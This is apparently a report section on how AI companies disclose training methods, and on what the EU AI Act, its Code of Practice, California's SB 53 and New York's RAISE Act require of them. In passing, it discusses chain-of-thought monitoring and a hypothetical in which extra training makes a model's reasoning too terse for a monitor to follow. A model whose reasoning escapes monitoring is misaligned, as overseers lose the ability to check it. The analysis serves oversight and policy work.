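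The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The latest drop exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies that all scored badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 50. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 did worse in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report also fell from 74% to 30%, and Anthropic was among those that stopped.

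### What the scores miss

DeepSeek's score of 32 is the clearest sign that an overall score is a poor guide to training disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) confirms that the score was for R1, the model with the unusually full training recipe. DeepSeek finished nine points below the average because the index covers so much else, including accountability and how people use the models, two areas where companies outside the United States did particularly badly. Someone who wants to know how a company trained its model has to look at the individual indicators rather than the total.

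The index also can't show whether a company has changed its method. It grades one model per company, and for OpenAI that was o3, even though OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out in December. A company that reused the same passage about training, as OpenAI has done, could earn the same points for it each time.

The researchers also have no access to the training itself, so a company can get as much credit for a confident but mistaken description as for an accurate one. Anthropic's first account of the puzzles it had used to train Claude Opus 4.5 was a confident mistake of this kind.

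Newer comparisons of system cards focus on tests. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 cards totaling about 476,000 words and tried to fit the most useful facts about each model onto a trading card. It found that companies often run different tests, or run the same benchmark with different settings, so the results are hard to compare. It did not grade what the cards disclose about training.

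A useful score for that purpose could be based on whether the company disclosed just three things about each new model: any change in method since the last one, what the training rewarded, and which scorers could read the chain of thought. DeepSeek would do well on the last two for R1, and OpenAI would earn partial credit for stating in GPT-6 Astra's card that grading had put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning.

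## What the law in Europe and the United States requires

In the European Union, the developer of a general-purpose AI model must document how it trained the model and give regulators that documentation on request. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, require large companies to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Neither state law explicitly requires companies to describe their training methods, publicly or privately.

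### The AI Act's technical documentation

The EU's AI Act covers "providers", meaning companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market under their own name. They must write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the required contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters (its weights). Providers must also describe the "training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what they designed the model to optimise for. They must record the computing power they used, which OpenAI withheld for GPT-4.

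This covers level 2 of the yardstick and much of level 3. What a company designed its model to optimise for is close to what the training rewarded. The annex doesn't mention what a scorer could see, but a decision to keep scorers away from the chain of thought is surely a key design choice if the company relies on that text for monitoring. An accidental exposure of the reasoning, like Anthropic's, is harder to count as a design choice because nobody chose it.

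On request, a provider must give the documentation to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Both must protect trade secrets. The public has no right to read the documentation.

Companies that build products on someone else's model get a shorter version. It includes the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it, but not the training methods (SpringLex, 2024). A hospital that built a diagnostic tool on GPT-6 Astra would be entitled to learn roughly where the data came from, but not whether a scorer had penalised anything in the model's reasoning.

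The public gets a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, which OpenAI follows in its summaries for GPT-5.2 and Astra. A company can complete the summary without describing any of the rewards it used in training.

These duties begin when a model reaches the market. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then, so the documentation rules probably would not have covered RLSlow until OpenAI released o1. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have until August 2027 to comply.

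### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act does not specify how much detail is enough. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they will comply. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025) covers the documentation for authorities and for companies that build on a model, and includes a standard form that indicates who may receive each item.

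On the form, companies describe the main stages of training in general terms and give reasons for their main choices. Only the authorities may ask for these answers. The suggested length is a few hundred words, which is more than the 110 or so in Astra's system card but too little for anyone to reproduce the training. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of what they document but does not require it.

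The safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so the chapter covers the leading companies' main models. For each one, a signatory has to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report without being asked, normally by the time the model goes on sale.

The report must describe at a high level how the company developed the model, including the training method and data, and how these differ from those of its other models on the market. This is both a level 1 and a level 2 duty, and it applies whether or not the change affected a test score or decided the release. None of the three company frameworks contains an equivalent. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it.

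The wording still gives a company wide discretion over how much detail to provide. The paragraph about reinforcement learning that OpenAI has reused since o3, plus a sentence saying the latest model had more of it, might count as "high-level". The comparison also covers only models on the market, so it can miss a method that a company tried and dropped between releases. But unlike the reader of a system card, a regulator who finds the description too thin can ask questions.

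Here too, little has to be made public. Signatories have to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report has to cover the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to include the comparison of training methods.

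OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the Code. PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* noted that the commercial reason for signing is continued access to European customers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still requires both to prepare the documentation in Annex XI. But Meta hasn't agreed to send the AI Office an account of how each model's training differs from the last, and would have to show in some other way that it manages systemic risks.

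For the first year, the Commission could do little to enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be

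€20 billion × 3% = €600 million

A provider also risks a fine if it answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This matters for training methods because outsiders have so far had to trust companies' descriptions of them. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can request access to source code as well as the model. If that includes the code that sends the scorers their input, the Commission's experts could check a sample of that input, which would have caught Anthropic's larger error.

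### What California requires companies to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A company that releases such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, has to publish a transparency report no later than the release. The report must contain:

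- the company's website and a way to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework.

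Neither list includes the training method, although some facts about training could still be covered. For example, if a company's framework names safety training as a protection, that training would be one of the "other steps". The company would only need to summarize it, and the sentence "we trained the model to refuse dangerous requests" would probably be enough. The legislators encouraged companies to disclose more, in line with the industry's best practices, and allowed them to use a system card as the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can therefore meet these requirements with what their system cards already say about training.

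More efficient algorithms could also bring a capable and risky model below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out. For example, if a model needs 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations with an old method, a model with the same abilities would need 0.75 × 10²⁶ with a method twice as efficient, and the law would not require a transparency report for it. This probably doesn't matter for the largest companies' main models, but it could for smaller ones. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the threshold.

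Regulators in California learn little more about training than the public does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. A developer could report in them that a new training method made an internal model harder to monitor, but the developer decides what to assess and how to summarise the assessment.

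### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Under SB 53, a company may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted text for five years. OpenAI's voluntary framework doesn't require the company to mark what it leaves out. But unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 doesn't make companies weigh a trade secret against the benefit to society of disclosing it. And since a company only has to publish summaries, it can leave out a fact about training without having to report a redaction.

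The ban on misleading statements may do more for training disclosure than the list of contents. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A company could break the law if it publicly argued that a model was safe because no scorer had read its chain of thought, when it knew that one had.

A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This would protect a company that had searched its training runs and missed something. A company that had never searched would have a weaker defence, particularly now that OpenAI has shown that the search can be automated. Unfortunately, this makes it safest for such a company not to mention the subject.

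The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. For a company with billions in revenue, the publicity would probably do more harm than the fine.

A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation, which is a problem because many frameworks contain phrases like "as appropriate". Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

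Whistleblowers are the most likely source of information about training, but SB 53's special protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who writes scorers and notices that one has access to the model's reasoning may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York's version

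New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators replaced the original definition of large developers, which was based on computing power, with one based on revenue, as in California.

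The two laws are now nearly identical on what a company must publish. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same contents for a transparency report, in almost the same words, and again does not include the training method. The laws also share the same redaction rule and exemption for honest mistakes. One small difference is that New York requires a framework to describe the company's practices "in detail".

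New York's enforcement is somewhat stricter than California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and they need the regulator's agreement to use an alternative schedule for their internal risk summaries. Large developers must also file a statement that identifies their owners and contacts, but it does not have to describe their models.

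For training methods, the biggest difference is that New York's regulator can add to the list of required disclosures. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could propose, for instance, that each transparency report state whether a scorer had access to the model's chain of thought. It would not need a new law to try this, though companies would presumably object that the answer is a trade secret or that the office had exceeded its powers. From 2028, the office must also publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act.

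### How the companies comply

Companies have made most of their promises about training in voluntary policies, which are separate from the documents they wrote to comply with these laws. OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May. It serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework OpenAI prepared under the European Code. METR had sketched a similar combined document, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), in November 2025.

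Under the general rule in this document, a company must update its model report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting a model's risks. OpenAI's promise to update its European model reports when further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities is one example of this rule. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the updated report.

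Suppose OpenAI gave a released model extra reinforcement learning that penalised long chains of thought. The model's test scores stayed the same, but its reasoning became too terse for a monitor to follow. If OpenAI had accepted the model's risks partly because of that monitor, it would need to update its report under the general rule. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed. It could therefore miss the problem at the six-month check, and would then update the report only if someone noticed the problem and applied the general rule.

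OpenAI could also use its wording to answer the Midas Project's complaint that the cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra lacked risk tiers. In the framework, OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. This defense is weaker for hacking, where its tiers are well defined.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, and has its own capability tiers. Anthropic says it will use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

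That division affects which promises the states can enforce. Anthropic's duty to report noteworthy changes in its safety measures is in its voluntary policy, and OpenAI's promise to publish decisive facts about a model's development is in its Preparedness Framework, which is also voluntary. If either company broke its promise, California probably couldn't fine it for failing to follow its legal framework. The Attorney General might argue otherwise in OpenAI's case, because the company writes that the two frameworks together describe its practices. A false statement in a Risk Report could still break the law, since the ban on false statements isn't limited to compliance documents.

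Google seems to use one document, its Frontier Safety Framework, for both purposes. Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law* listed no separate compliance document for the company around mid-2026. If Google does rely on the framework to comply with SB 53, California could enforce all of the framework's commitments, but none of them is a promise to the public about training.

The framework does set out when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, which SB 53 leaves to each large developer. Google uses the same test for a "substantial modification" as it does for whether a later version needs another full assessment, and the test requires a material gain in capability. A version whose reasoning was no longer visible but that scored the same as before might not qualify, so Google could release it without a new report. Google would have to defend that interpretation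 if the Attorney General thought the change substantial.

Legal deadlines seem to have made companies publish more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But it concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

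### The bills before Congress

None of the three main federal bills pending in early December 2026 is known to require companies to publish their training methods. Any training detail would most likely go to the new regulator that each bill would set up in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that under all three bills this regulator would have advanced models evaluated and could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing a model, so officials could presumably ask how it was trained before they decided. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could learn much more than any report contains. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced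 AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists model cards, independent audits and incident reports among the requirements of the act's July version, but not training methods. The July version was meant to replace differing state rules with a national standard, but none of the current bills would override stronger state laws.

### Whether regulators get the detail and the public gets summaries

European law mostly requires companies to give the details of training to regulators and only summaries to the public. Law in the United States does not fit this pattern well.

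| Rules | What regulators receive about the training method | What the public receives about it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Methods, design choices and what the model optimises for, on request | Nothing; a summary covers the data |
| EU Code of Practice | A high-level description, and how it differs from the company's other models | Nothing required |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
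| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing specific, unless the new office adds it | Nothing specific, unless the new office adds it |

In Europe, the AI Office can learn that a training method has changed, what kind of method it is and some of what the training rewarded, while the public gets a description of the data. California and New York don't require companies to give training details to anyone, including regulators. Their regulators privately receive mostly further summaries.

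CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. This helps explain why the state laws require companies to publish the kinds of frameworks and test results they were already publishing, but don't require them to start disclosing what their training rewards.

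There is little sign that the laws have made public accounts of training worse. OpenAI's system cards now contain less about data, a subject its European summaries cover. But the company had settled on its paragraph about reinforcement learning by April 2025, before the Commission published the Code or either state passed its law.

The European arrangement could still help people who never see the documents. A regulator who learns that a company has started to score its model's reasoning can ask for new tests or insist on better safeguards. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works, because the AI Office has to protect commercial secrets and the public can't compare a company's private description of its training with the one in its system card.
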